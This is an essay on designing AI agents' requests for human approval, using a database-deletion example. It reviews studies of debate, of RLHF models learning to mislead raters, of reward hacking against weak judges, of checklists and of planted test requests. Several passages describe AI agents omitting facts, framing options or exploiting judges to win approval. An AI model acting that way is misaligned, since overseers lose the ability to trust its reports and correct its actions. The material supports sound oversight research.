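> Deleting customers_old tonight would leave an untested backup as the only copy of 48,000 customer records. You told me, "Don't delete anything we can't restore." The backup last passed a test four months ago (backup log). The command is DROP TABLE customers_old, on the live database. I estimate an 8% chance of a $300,000 loss, against a saving of $20,000. I don't know whether anyone used the table more than 30 days ago, because the access log goes back only that far. I have not asked the finance team.

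None of these facts is new, but the backup's age now appears next to the instruction that makes it important. In a longer request, the agent could have mentioned the instruction on the first page and the backup test on the third, leaving the overseer to connect them.

A fuller screen also costs more. The best one took about 17 seconds longer than the bare prompt, or 47 cents of the reviewer's time at $100 an hour, and volunteers using it refused 5.8 percentage points more of the good requests. If each wrongful refusal wastes $100 of work, the fuller screen costs about $6.30 extra per good request. But volunteers also refused 30.8 points more of the bad requests, so the screen is worth using when the chance of a bad action multiplied by the possible loss exceeds about $20.

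A routine request with a 0.1% chance of a $50,000 loss has an expected loss of $50, which is enough to justify the fuller screen. If a tired overseer gained only half as much from that screen, the threshold would rise to about $41, and the $50 would still narrowly exceed it. The expected loss from the deletion is $24,000.

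## When the briefer wants a yes

An agent that asks for approval also writes the case for it, and it often can't finish its task if the overseer refuses. Judges face a similar problem when they hear only one side. The FBI must ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for permission to monitor a suspected foreign agent in the United States. The judge can refuse, but the target doesn't know about the application, and normally nobody argues against it.

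### The applications to monitor Carter Page

In October 2016, the FBI applied to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. It later applied for three renewals. A different judge considered each application, and all four approved, which allowed about 11 months of surveillance. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. (FISA is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law behind such orders.)

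Many of the missing facts would have weakened the case. For example, the FBI cited Page's past contacts with Russian intelligence officers as evidence against him. It left out that another US agency had approved Page as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, that Page had told this agency about some of those contacts, and that one of its employees thought he had been candid. When a Justice Department lawyer drafting the first application asked about Page's relationship with the agency, the FBI agent on the case replied that it was "dated" and "outside scope", although the relationship overlapped with some of the contacts in the application.

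The FBI also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer whom a research firm had hired to look into Trump's ties to Russia. One report alleged that Page was working with Russia as an intermediary for Paul Manafort, Trump's campaign manager. Page had told an FBI informant in a recorded conversation that he had "literally never met" Manafort, but the FBI left this out.

Before the last two renewals, the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, whose account contradicted key claims in the reports. The FBI told the court only that it had found the source "truthful and cooperative". A judge would naturally have taken this to mean that the source had confirmed what Steele wrote.

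The inspector general found no documents or testimony showing that the case agents had intentionally misled anyone, or that political bias had influenced the decision to seek surveillance. But the agents' explanations were unsatisfactory. Some said they hadn't recognised that a fact was relevant, or had thought it unimportant. The inspector general concluded that they may have substituted their own judgment of the evidence for the court's. More seriously, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page was "not a source" for the other agency. The inspector general declined to speculate about whether the judges would have refused surveillance if they had known everything.

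The FBI did have a procedure for checking applications. An agent had to find a document supporting each factual statement, but if the statement came from an informant, the document only had to show that the informant had said it. This procedure can't catch missing facts, and it didn't work very well for catching false statements either. *Justice Department Inspector General Finds Broader Pattern of Errors in FISA Applications* (Setzer, 2020) reports on a follow-up audit of 29 other applications. The supporting files were missing for four, and the other 25 all had errors or poorly supported facts.

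### What candour would require of an agent

A lawyer can usually leave unfavourable facts for the other side to raise. When a judge hears only one side, the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct require the lawyer to disclose every material fact, including facts that hurt the lawyer's own case. The surveillance court also requires disclosure of all material facts. Under FBI policy, a fact is material if it is relevant to whether the court should find probable cause.

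For an agent, a fact is material if it could change the overseer's answer. Suppose the agent finds a message from last March in which the finance team asked for a record from customers_old. It decides the request was a one-off and leaves the message out of the briefing. The agent may be right, but the overseer may know that the auditors come every March. The agent should report the message, explain why it discounted it, and let the overseer decide how much the message matters.

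If the overseer asks a direct question, the agent should supply the record along with its answer. The lawyer who asked about Page's relationship with the other agency got only the case agent's description. The other agency's memo would have shown that the description was wrong. An agent should look again for contrary evidence each time it repeats a request. The seven errors and omissions in the FBI's first application stayed in all three renewals.

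Checking each claim against the action log has the same weakness as the FBI's procedure, because it starts from what the agent chose to write. To find omissions, the check has to start from the log. A second model could search the log and list reasons to refuse before it sees the request. The software could then compare that list with what the agent reported. This wouldn't help with facts the agent never looked up.

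The agent can be candid by stating the best reason for refusing and linking to the weaker ones. Giving every doubt equal space would hide the main warning, as NASA's August 1985 briefing did.

### The options a yes-or-no question leaves out

An agent can be candid and still ask the wrong question. If it asks "Delete customers_old tonight?", the overseer can only choose yes or no, although by the agent's figures a third option is better than either.

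Suppose the backup is more reliable than in the earlier example, but the company is more likely to need the old records. A full test of the backup costs $1,000 and has a 90% chance of passing. If the test passes, the risk of loss from deleting the table is 1%, and the company deletes it. If the test fails, the risk is 71%, and the company keeps the table. The overall risk of deleting tonight without the test is still 8%.

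Deleting after a pass gains 0.99 × $20,000 − 0.01 × $300,000 = $16,800 on average. The test passes 90% of the time, so testing first gains 0.9 × $16,800 − $1,000 = $14,120.

| Option | Average result |
|---|---|
| Delete tonight | loss of $5,600 |
| Keep the table | 0 |
| Test the backup, then delete only if it passes | gain of about $14,100 |

An overseer who refuses the deletion is right to do so but still misses the $14,100 that testing first would gain on average. This loss is harder to notice when the request is worth approving. If the risk of deleting tonight were 4% and the other figures stayed the same, deletion would gain $7,200 on average, and the overseer would be right to approve it over doing nothing. Testing first would still gain about $14,100. An overseer could therefore answer every request correctly, with a perfect d′, and lose about half the available benefit.

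A weaker test with the same cost and pass rate would still be better than keeping the table, as long as the risk after a pass is below about 5.9%.

An agent that wants a yes can also manipulate a list of options, for example by comparing its proposal only with two that nobody would choose. Developers can make this harder by requiring every serious request to include certain options: doing nothing, learning more with the least time and money, and the version that is easiest to undo, such as renaming the table instead of deleting it. The agent should give the same kinds of figures for each option, so it can't describe the savings of one and only the risks of another.

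### One adviser or two

The overseer may also need to hear from someone who doesn't want a yes. Researchers have tested this by giving judges either one AI adviser that argues for an answer (consultancy) or two that argue for opposite answers (debate). *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person who accepts or refuses a single model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

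Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about science fiction stories that only the AI advisers could read. The advisers could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. People answered more accurately with one adviser than with none, and more accurately still with two. When the researchers made the advisers more persuasive, AI models acting as judges became more accurate with two advisers but less accurate with one.

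A lone adviser did worse than a pair in a test of claims about COVID-19. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged a claim, questioned one or two advisers over three rounds, and judged it again. Two advisers improved their accuracy by about seven points, while one slightly reduced it. Participants' stated confidence earned a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.231 with two advisers and 0.335 with one. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than participants did with one adviser.

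The most recent of these studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), involved 507 people and questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Debate again helped, but consultancy did not.

| Human judges | One adviser | Two opposing advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, stories | 78% (60% unaided) | 88% (60% unaided) |
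| 2025, COVID-19 claims | 60.0% (61.4% before) | 70.1% (63.2% before) |
| 2026, science and technology | 48.8% (51.3% before) | 57.6% (41.3% before) |

The 2026 gain is probably smaller than it looks. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may have been due to chance. The percentages imply about 90 people in that group and 80 in the other, too few to be sure that the nine-point difference in final accuracy is real. But all three studies found results in the same direction, even though they used different questions and advisers.

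They also make a lone adviser look worse than it might be in practice, because the adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time, whereas most requests from a competent agent are reasonable. Based on Rahman and colleagues' figures, people reached the right answer 84% of the time when the lone adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. With two advisers, people reached the right answer 70% of the time. If people kept responding the same way, one adviser would produce better decisions than two as long as it was right more than about 70% of the time.

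That calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If following wrong advice is fifteen times as bad as rejecting good advice, as in the deletion case, the second adviser is worth having until the first is right about 97% of the time. The true figure may be higher, because people who know an adviser is usually right will probably question it less.

### When a second voice helps

Adding a critic does not always help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate, consultancy and unaided judgment on nine tasks, with AI models as the judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it clearly beat unaided judgment only when the advisers had a text that the judge couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, the results were mixed.

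This favours adding a critic to approval requests, since the agent has seen far more than the overseer. The critic must have access to the same files and logs as the agent, because if it reads only the agent's request, it knows no more than the overseer does.

In the same study, a lone adviser could choose which answer to defend, which is closer to what an agent does. The judges found the adviser equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. When the adviser had an opponent, they were slightly less likely to accept right answers and much more likely to reject wrong ones.

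Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps. One model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged it. In three of five combinations of models, the critic helped: judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many right ones as they did without a critic. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them.

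Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and a human judge might behave differently. But the explanation is plausible, and it suggests how to write a critique. The critic should point to something the overseer can check:

> According to the request, nobody is known to use customers_old, but the finance team asked for a record from it on 12 March (message). The agent read this message but did not mention it. I found no other requests for its records in the past two years.

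The judges in these experiments got most of the benefit from one critique, and further rounds of argument brought no measurable gain. This matters when the overseer has only a minute or two, because a critique of this length takes about fifteen seconds to read.

A company might prefer to have another model read both sides and decide. Carro and colleagues found that this worked for some models and not others. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. People did best when several read the debate and voted. Weighting their votes by confidence gave 65.3% accuracy, up from 45.8% before the debate. Letting them discuss the question after reading did not improve accuracy further.

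Questioning the agent is a poor substitute for a critic. In preliminary tests, Elasky and colleagues found that letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect. A vague challenge may even mislead the overseer. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a model may treat a request to reconsider as evidence that its first answer was wrong, and abandon a correct answer. An overseer who asks "Are you sure?" therefore learns very little if the agent backs down. Specific questions, such as what the agent didn't check, are still useful.

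### What training for approval teaches

Training alone may lead an agent to write one-sided requests, even if it doesn't want anything in the human sense. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to give answers with high predicted ratings. If the rating is whether a person approved a request, the agent can score higher by proposing better actions or by making bad ones look better.

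In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, but the work was hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one of the story tests, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read.

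This evidence is weaker than it first appeared. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that predicted ratings never saw the stories. The critics repeated one version of the training with the full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no sign of the earlier problem. They didn't repeat the tests with people or the programming experiment, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

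The critique shows that the experiment was a poor model of ordinary training, but the experiment may be a better model of training on approvals. An overseer who sees an approval prompt without the evidence is much like a rater who hasn't read the story, and can reward an agent only for sounding right. Giving overseers the evidence may therefore improve the agent's training as well as the decision.

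*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in models that acted as shopping assistants, tested before and after training for user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature the customer wanted, it said that the product had it 20.9% of the time before the training and 84.5% afterwards. When the assistant's information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

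The researchers also estimated what the models internally treated as true, and this had changed much less than what the models told the customer. The training seems to have made the models less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. They also made more accurate but misleading statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. These were small models, and larger ones may respond differently, but "truthful and cooperative" was also both accurate and misleading.

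A critic can help during training too. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. The judge remained reliable for much longer when a critic could attack each solution. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when trained with an answer key.

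The critic was rewarded when the judge rejected a solution, so it also had an incentive to mislead. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The researchers stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, although that sometimes left too little room for a good explanation. If a company rewarded a critic for every refusal, the critic would be as biased as an agent rewarded for every approval.

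### Rewarding honest briefings

Developers could instead reward the agent when the overseer decides correctly. Suppose they prepare 100 test requests, 20 of which are bad. If they rewarded approval, an agent that got all 100 approved would score 100, and an agent whose honest briefings led the overseer to refuse only the 20 bad ones would score 80. If they rewarded correct decisions, the first agent would score 80 and the second 100.

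This requires test cases with known answers and enough people to judge them. Wen and colleagues note that reliable judgments of correctness, made by experts without time limits, are too expensive for large-scale training. An agent could also earn the full reward by using a false argument to lead the overseer to the right decision.

Developers could also reward agents for writing briefings that a weaker model can check. Elasky and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers repeatedly trained a model to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. An agent trained this way might learn to write "No reads in 30 days (access log)" instead of "The table appears unused". But the method rewards clear reasoning rather than true conclusions. For example, a briefing could clearly report a successful backup test and cite the log that confirms it, even though the agent tested the wrong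 backup.

For stated probabilities, developers can use the Brier score. If the agent believes the chance of loss is p but states q, its expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second is the penalty for misstating the belief, and it is zero only when the agent states what it believes. An agent that believes the probability is 10% expects a score of 0.0900 if it says 10%. If it says 2%, it expects 0.1 × 0.98² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.0964, which is worse.

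The Brier score gives the agent only a weak incentive to be honest. In the deletion case, an agent that believes the probability is 8% but reports 6% would get under the 6.25% threshold for approval, and its expected Brier score would worsen by only 0.02², or 0.0004. If the developer combined the Brier score with even a small reward for approval, the agent would do better by lying. The developer has to remove the approval reward, because the Brier score can't outweigh it near the threshold.

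Refusals create another problem because they leave no outcome to score. If the overseer rejects the table's deletion, nobody finds out whether it would have caused a loss. Suppose the developer gives the agent one point minus its Brier score after each approved action and nothing after a refusal. An agent that honestly reports a 10% chance of loss expects 0.91 if the overseer approves, so it still has a strong reason to seek approval. If the developer instead only subtracts the Brier score, the agent expects −0.09 after an approval and zero after a refusal, so it does better by frightening the overseer into refusing. To avoid both incentives, the developer could carry out a random sample of requests on copies of the company's systems, whatever the overseer decided, and train only on those.

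The Brier score also assesses only the stated probability. An agent could state 8% honestly and still leave out the finance team's message or exaggerate the $20,000 saving. Developers would need to combine the score with rewards for correct decisions and a check for omissions. The experiments above trained models to answer questions, write programs, solve mathematics problems or recommend products, so it is uncertain how well any of these rewards would work for approval requests.

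### Whether the agent should recommend

A recommendation saves the overseer effort, especially when the best option is one they might not have considered, such as testing the backup first. But it can also keep them from thinking for themselves. In the COVID-19 experiment, 74.7% of people who started with the wrong answer ended up right after a lone adviser correctly disagreed with them, but only 49.3% of people who started with the right answer stayed right after a lone adviser wrongly disagreed.

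These figures measure the influence of an adviser's whole argument, not of the recommendation alone. None of the experiments gave people the same evidence with and without a recommendation, so they can't show how much harm an agent would avoid by leaving out the recommendation.

The rule that intelligence analysts should not recommend a decision probably does not carry over fully to agents. Unlike an analyst, an agent that asks "Delete customers_old?" has already proposed something, and the overseer will assume that it favours deletion. An agent that may not write "I recommend" can still list its preferred option first or describe the alternative as a delay. If it recommends openly, the overseer at least knows which option it prefers, and its developer can later count how often such recommendations were right.

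For routine decisions, the agent should therefore recommend an option if it has a good record. When a mistake would be very serious, the order in which the agent presents information matters more. It could show the options and their figures first, then a critic's objection, and finally its recommendation with the fact most likely to change it. Some designs also ask the overseer for a judgment before showing any advice.

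The agent should also be able to recommend a refusal. An agent that has spent three hours preparing to delete a table may find at the last step that the deletion isn't worth the risk. If its developer counts that as a failed task, it will learn in training to ask for approval anyway. The developer should give it full credit for saying that it no longer recommends the deletion.

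## Making the reader take an active part, and testing whether it worked

An overseer can read an accurate, well-organized request and still misunderstand it, or click "Allow" without taking it in. A briefing is finished only when the overseer can use it to decide. Hospitals have the same problem when one doctor briefs the next at a change of shift, and many now ask the incoming doctor to repeat the main points back.

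### Handing over a patient

I-PASS, the most widely used programme for these handovers, takes its name from five parts:

- **I**llness severity: how sick the patient is;
- **P**atient summary: what has happened so far and what the plan is;
- **A**ction list: what the incoming doctor has to do;
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency planning: what might go wrong, and what to do if it does;
- **S**ynthesis by the receiver: the incoming doctor sums up the handover, so that the outgoing doctor can correct any mistake.

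Pilots, soldiers and nuclear plant operators already read critical messages back in this way, but doctors rarely did.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports what happened when nine hospitals trained the junior doctors on their children's wards in I-PASS. The researchers compared six months before the training with six months after it, covering 10,740 admissions:

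| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Unpreventable harm to patients | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Handovers took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, and it probably would have fallen too if staff had merely become worse at recording incidents. But the study had no comparison group, so the hospitals may have been improving anyway. The nurses who collected the reports also knew which period they were in, although the doctors who classified the incidents did not.

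Two hospitals that started with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions improved a great deal, but in the other seven combined, errors fell by only 13%, from 17.3 to 15.1. The programme also included a workshop, practice sessions, feedback from senior doctors and a poster campaign, so nobody can tell how much the read-back contributed.

Later studies agree that training changes how doctors hand over patients, but disagree on whether patients benefit. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) followed 32 hospitals. The share of observed handovers in which the receiver gave a good summary rose from 31% to 83%, and junior doctors reported 47% fewer harms from poor handovers. However, those doctors knew their hospital had adopted the programme. Several of the researchers also have a financial stake in a company that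 teaches I-PASS, although the company did not exist when they designed the study.

A more rigorous trial introduced I-PASS in random order at six children's intensive care units in Argentina. Handovers improved, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 per 1,000 days in hospital both with and without the programme. The plausible range was from 26% less harm to 34% more, which just excludes the 30% reduction in the 2014 study. Intensive care staff watch patients closely, so they may catch mistakes from poor handovers that staff elsewhere would miss. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that surgeons' written handovers were still better after 18 months, but readmissions had not changed significantly.

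### When a checklist became compulsory

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items for the operating team to confirm, such as the patient's identity. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) tested it in eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World*.

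Ontario then required its hospitals to use surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared results at 101 hospitals before and after they adopted a checklist. Complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%, and deaths did not fall significantly.

The study was large enough to detect an effect like the one in 2009. NEJM Journal Watch reports more than 100,000 procedures in each three-month period and a death rate of 0.71% beforehand, or at least 710 deaths. A drop as steep as the one in 2009 would have cut that to about 380.

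One explanation is that staff completed the forms by rote. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* summarises an editorial on the Ontario results by Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, who doubted that teams were using the checklist as faithfully as their hospitals reported. Urbach and colleagues worked from administrative records, which can't show whether a team discussed each item or just ticked it.

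There are other explanations. Three months may be too short for a team to change its habits. Ontario's death rate before the checklist was already lower than the 2009 study's rate after it, so there was less room to improve. The 2009 study also had no comparison group and may have overstated the benefit.

Results elsewhere are mixed. The review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a Scottish study in which the checklist was part of a national safety programme. Surgical deaths were 36.6% lower afterwards, with no similar improvement among other patients. But *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found no consistent benefit. A checklist may help when people use it to talk to each other, but requiring one does not guarantee that they will.

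### Reading a request back

An approval screen with a box for "I have read the backup report" invites the same rote completion. A read-back is harder to fake because the overseer has to supply an answer:

> Before you decide: what happens to the 48,000 records if we delete the table and the backup turns out not to work?

An overseer who answers "we lose them" has understood the main risk. If they answer "IT can get them back", somebody needs to explain the problem before they decide. The question should be about the fact most likely to reverse the decision. Asking for the table's name would be useless, because the overseer could copy it from the screen without understanding the risk. At $100 an hour, a 15-second answer costs about 42 cents.

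A read-back can reveal that the overseer misunderstood the request, but not that the request was false. If the agent wrongly reports that the backup passed its test, an attentive overseer will repeat the error. An agent trained to win approval may also have a reason to leave a misunderstanding uncorrected, which a doctor handing over a patient usually doesn't. A separate model with access to the action log should therefore check the overseer's answer.

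People can also understand a request and still judge it badly. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers using the best of the four screens answered most questions about the requests correctly but approved about a quarter of the bad requests. The hospital evidence comes mostly from doctors talking to each other, whereas typing an answer to software could become as automatic as ticking a box.

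### Forming a view before seeing the advice

A system can also make people think before they see its advice, which researchers call cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals, with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to answer before they saw the system's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to click to see it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

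Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more. This is a problem for approval requests, since the overseers most inclined to approve without much thought may benefit least.

More recent experiments suggest that answering before seeing advice gives people limited protection. In Rahman and colleagues' 2025 experiment, a lone adviser still talked many people out of right answers they had given first. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, where people also answered first, a lone adviser failed to improve accuracy. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice immediately, so answering first may still have helped somewhat.

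People who know little about a subject have no firm view to defend. An overseer who knows nothing about customers_old can't form a useful opinion before reading the request, so it would make more sense for the agent to show the facts first, ask the overseer to estimate the risk, and only then reveal its own estimate and recommendation.

A disagreement matters most when the break-even point, 6.25% for the old customer table, lies between the two estimates. If the overseer says 20% and the agent says 8%, both figures support a refusal. If the overseer says 10% and the agent says 3%, they should find out why, because the overseer may know something about the company that the agent doesn't.

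If this step takes 30 seconds, it costs 83 cents. Refusing the deletion saves $5,600 on average, so the step pays for itself if it raises the chance of refusal by 0.02 percentage points. For a routine request with a 0.1% chance of a $50,000 loss, it would have to raise the chance of catching a bad action by about 1.7 percentage points. That may be achievable, but an overseer who has to estimate a probability for every routine request will probably start typing the same number each time. The step should therefore be used only for the few requests with a lot at stake.

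### Two overseers with the same approval rate

A company that adds read-backs or first judgments needs to find out whether they work. The easiest figure to collect is the approval rate, but it says nothing about judgment. Suppose two overseers each receive 1,000 requests, 20 of them bad. One reads carefully, and the other refuses 30 requests at random:

| | Careful overseer | Random overseer |
|---|---|---|
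| Bad requests refused | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Good requests refused | 12 of 980 | 29 of 980 |
| Overall approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Unsafe approval rate | 10% | 95% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 98.8% | 97.0% |

A change in the approval rate is just as ambiguous, because the rate rises if the agent makes fewer unsafe requests but also if the overseer stops reading the requests. The company needs to track separately how often overseers approve unsafe requests and how often they approve legitimate ones, which requires knowing which requests were unsafe.

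Ordinary records rarely show whether the overseer decided correctly. A bad approval may do no visible harm for months, and a refused action has no outcome to check. The company could have independent reviewers examine a random sample of requests, including refused ones, without seeing the overseer's answers. This gives a good estimate of the legitimate approval rate. But if one request in a thousand is bad, a sample of 500 will usually contain none or one, which is too few to estimate the unsafe approval rate.

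### Planting bad requests

Airport security has the same difficulty, because very few bags contain weapons. Software adds images of weapons to some of the X-rays that screeners examine. After the screener decides whether to flag the bag, the software reveals that it was a test. A company can also plant bad requests among the real requests an overseer reviews, as long as approving the planted ones has no effect. Anthropic's study used this method once with each of its 1,053 testers.

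Suppose an overseer answers 100 requests a day and one in 50 is planted. After 20 working days, the overseer has seen 40 planted requests. If they refused 24, their estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%. That estimate is precise enough to identify someone who approves everything, but not to measure a modest improvement. To reliably detect a rise from 60% to 70%, the company would need about 350 planted requests before the change and 350 after it, which would take nine overseers a month each time. It should therefore pool results across overseers to compare briefing formats instead of ranking individual overseers.

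The planted requests must resemble the bad requests that an agent might make. If they are all obviously destructive commands, the test won't show whether overseers would notice a report that contains forbidden invoice rows. If their style is unusual, overseers may learn to recognise the tests. One solution is to take real requests and change one important fact in each, such as the recipient or the result of a backup test.

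Overseers can also state how sure they are that each request is sound. The company knows whether each planted request is sound, so it can grade these estimates with the Brier score. An overseer who is 90% sure that a planted bad request is sound scores 0.81, and one who is 60% sure scores 0.36. Both may have approved it, but the less certain overseer is more likely to ask for a second opinion.

If one real request in a thousand is bad and one request in 50 is a planted test, about 95% of the bad requests an overseer sees will be tests. The overseer may then correctly refuse a real attack but not report it, assuming it was a test. The software should identify each test as soon as the overseer answers, so the overseer knows that any other request was real. It also shouldn't use answers to the tests to train the agent, because the agent didn't write those requests.

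Frequent tests may also make overseers more suspicious of good requests, although a higher share of bad requests did not make people more alert in Yan's study. If this happens, the company can see it in the share of legitimate requests that overseers approve.

The tests also deceive overseers. Employers can make the tests fairer by saying in advance that they will happen, though not when, and by explaining what the results are for. An overseer who misses planted requests may have had a hundred prompts to answer that day, each with too little information. Punishing the overseer would leave those problems in place and give overseers a reason to refuse anything unfamiliar.

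### Proposed formats for requests

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) is one of the most detailed proposals for what a request for approval should contain. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Sato labels it "Standards Track", but this is only an aim. The status page for the June version lists it as an individual's document that has not entered any stream for publication as a standard. The current version, from September, expires in March 2027.

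Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives its customers similar guidance. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends that a request include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact, and the history of what the agent has done. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* adds the data sources, and recommends highlighting the main factors in the decision while keeping the full record available.

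| | Sato | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Required | Recommended |
| Agent's goal or reasoning | Goal and type of reasoning | Reasoning |
| Agent's confidence | One number | Not listed |
| Possible harm | Not among the general fields | Impact assessment |
| Agent's record | Summary of a trust score | History of its actions |
| Other options | For some kinds of request | Not listed |

Neither list has a general field for the overseer's instructions, quoted word for word, or for what the agent did not check. The draft does require the agent to state its limitations when its confidence is too low or it is outside its competence. The draft's single number for confidence could confuse overseers, who might read it as either a likelihood or a measure of the evidence.

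The draft has some sensible protections. While a request is pending, the agent can read and plan but can't change the thing it asked about, so it can't quietly continue by another route. The software that delivers the request may not shorten or summarise it, which would stop it from dropping caveats before the overseer sees them.

But the draft makes some refusals harder than approvals. An overseer can usually approve without giving a reason, except in medicine, aviation and nuclear power. To stop the agent's session, they must write an explanation that includes a safety reason, and to redirect the agent, they must specify another action. A plain "deny" is available only for certain requests made before an action, and even this is marked in the draft as awaiting confirmation. A tired overseer will tend to choose whatever takes least effort, so refusing should be at least as easy as approving.

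The draft also includes a check for rubber-stamping. Software scores the overseer's readiness from 0 to 1, based on speed (25%), variety of decisions (20%), written explanations (20%), time worked (20%) and signs of emotional strain (15%). If the score falls below 0.40 and there is another warning sign, such as three approvals in under ten seconds each, the software accepts no approvals from that person for 30 minutes by default.

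This score can be wrong in both directions. Suppose an expert starts work and approves ten harmless requests in a row, each in under three seconds, without writing any of the recommended explanations. The expert gets zero for speed, variety and explanations, and full marks for the rest. The total is 0.35, so the software blocks further approvals. A colleague who approves ten requests without reading them, but leaves each on the screen for the usual 45 seconds, gets the same marks plus full marks for speed. That total is 0.60, so the software does nothing. Planted requests would tell the two reviewers apart.

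The draft also forbids showing overseers their scores directly. That may make the scores harder to manipulate, but employers would then be monitoring staff with a number the staff can't easily check or challenge.

Neither proposal includes a test on people. AWS warns that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals". This fits the evidence on repeated prompts, but AWS cites no experiment showing that its format does better. The draft has no section on trials with overseers, and its cut-offs of 0.40 and three seconds are defaults that operators would have to check. A company could test either format in a randomised trial with planted requests.

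### When nobody answers

A request also needs a rule for what happens when nobody responds. Under the draft, each person on an ordered list has at least 60 seconds to respond. The operator chooses in advance whether the software then passes the request to the next person, suspends the work, ends the session or approves the action automatically. If nobody on the list responds, the software must suspend the work or end the session. AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or using a safe default, which normally means blocking the action.

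Automatic approval is rubber-stamping without a person, because it treats good and bad requests alike. The draft allows it only for actions that a separate written policy permits, and bans it for any type of action the operator has labelled high-value. These limits depend on the operator foreseeing which actions could do harm. If the policy permitted table deletions and nobody had labelled them high-value, a request to delete customers_old sent at 2 a.m. could be approved automatically while the overseer was asleep.

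Stopping isn't always safe. An agent that pauses halfway through moving a database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. It should ask before it starts, while doing nothing is still harmless.

Deadlines can also put pressure on the overseer. The draft allows at most three reminders to each person about a request, and they may state the time remaining but not otherwise urge a quick decision. Each person can postpone a request once. An agent could go further and state in the request what silence will mean:

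> If nobody answers by 6 p.m., I will leave the table as it is and ask again tomorrow.

The overseer then has no reason to approve in a hurry at 5:55.
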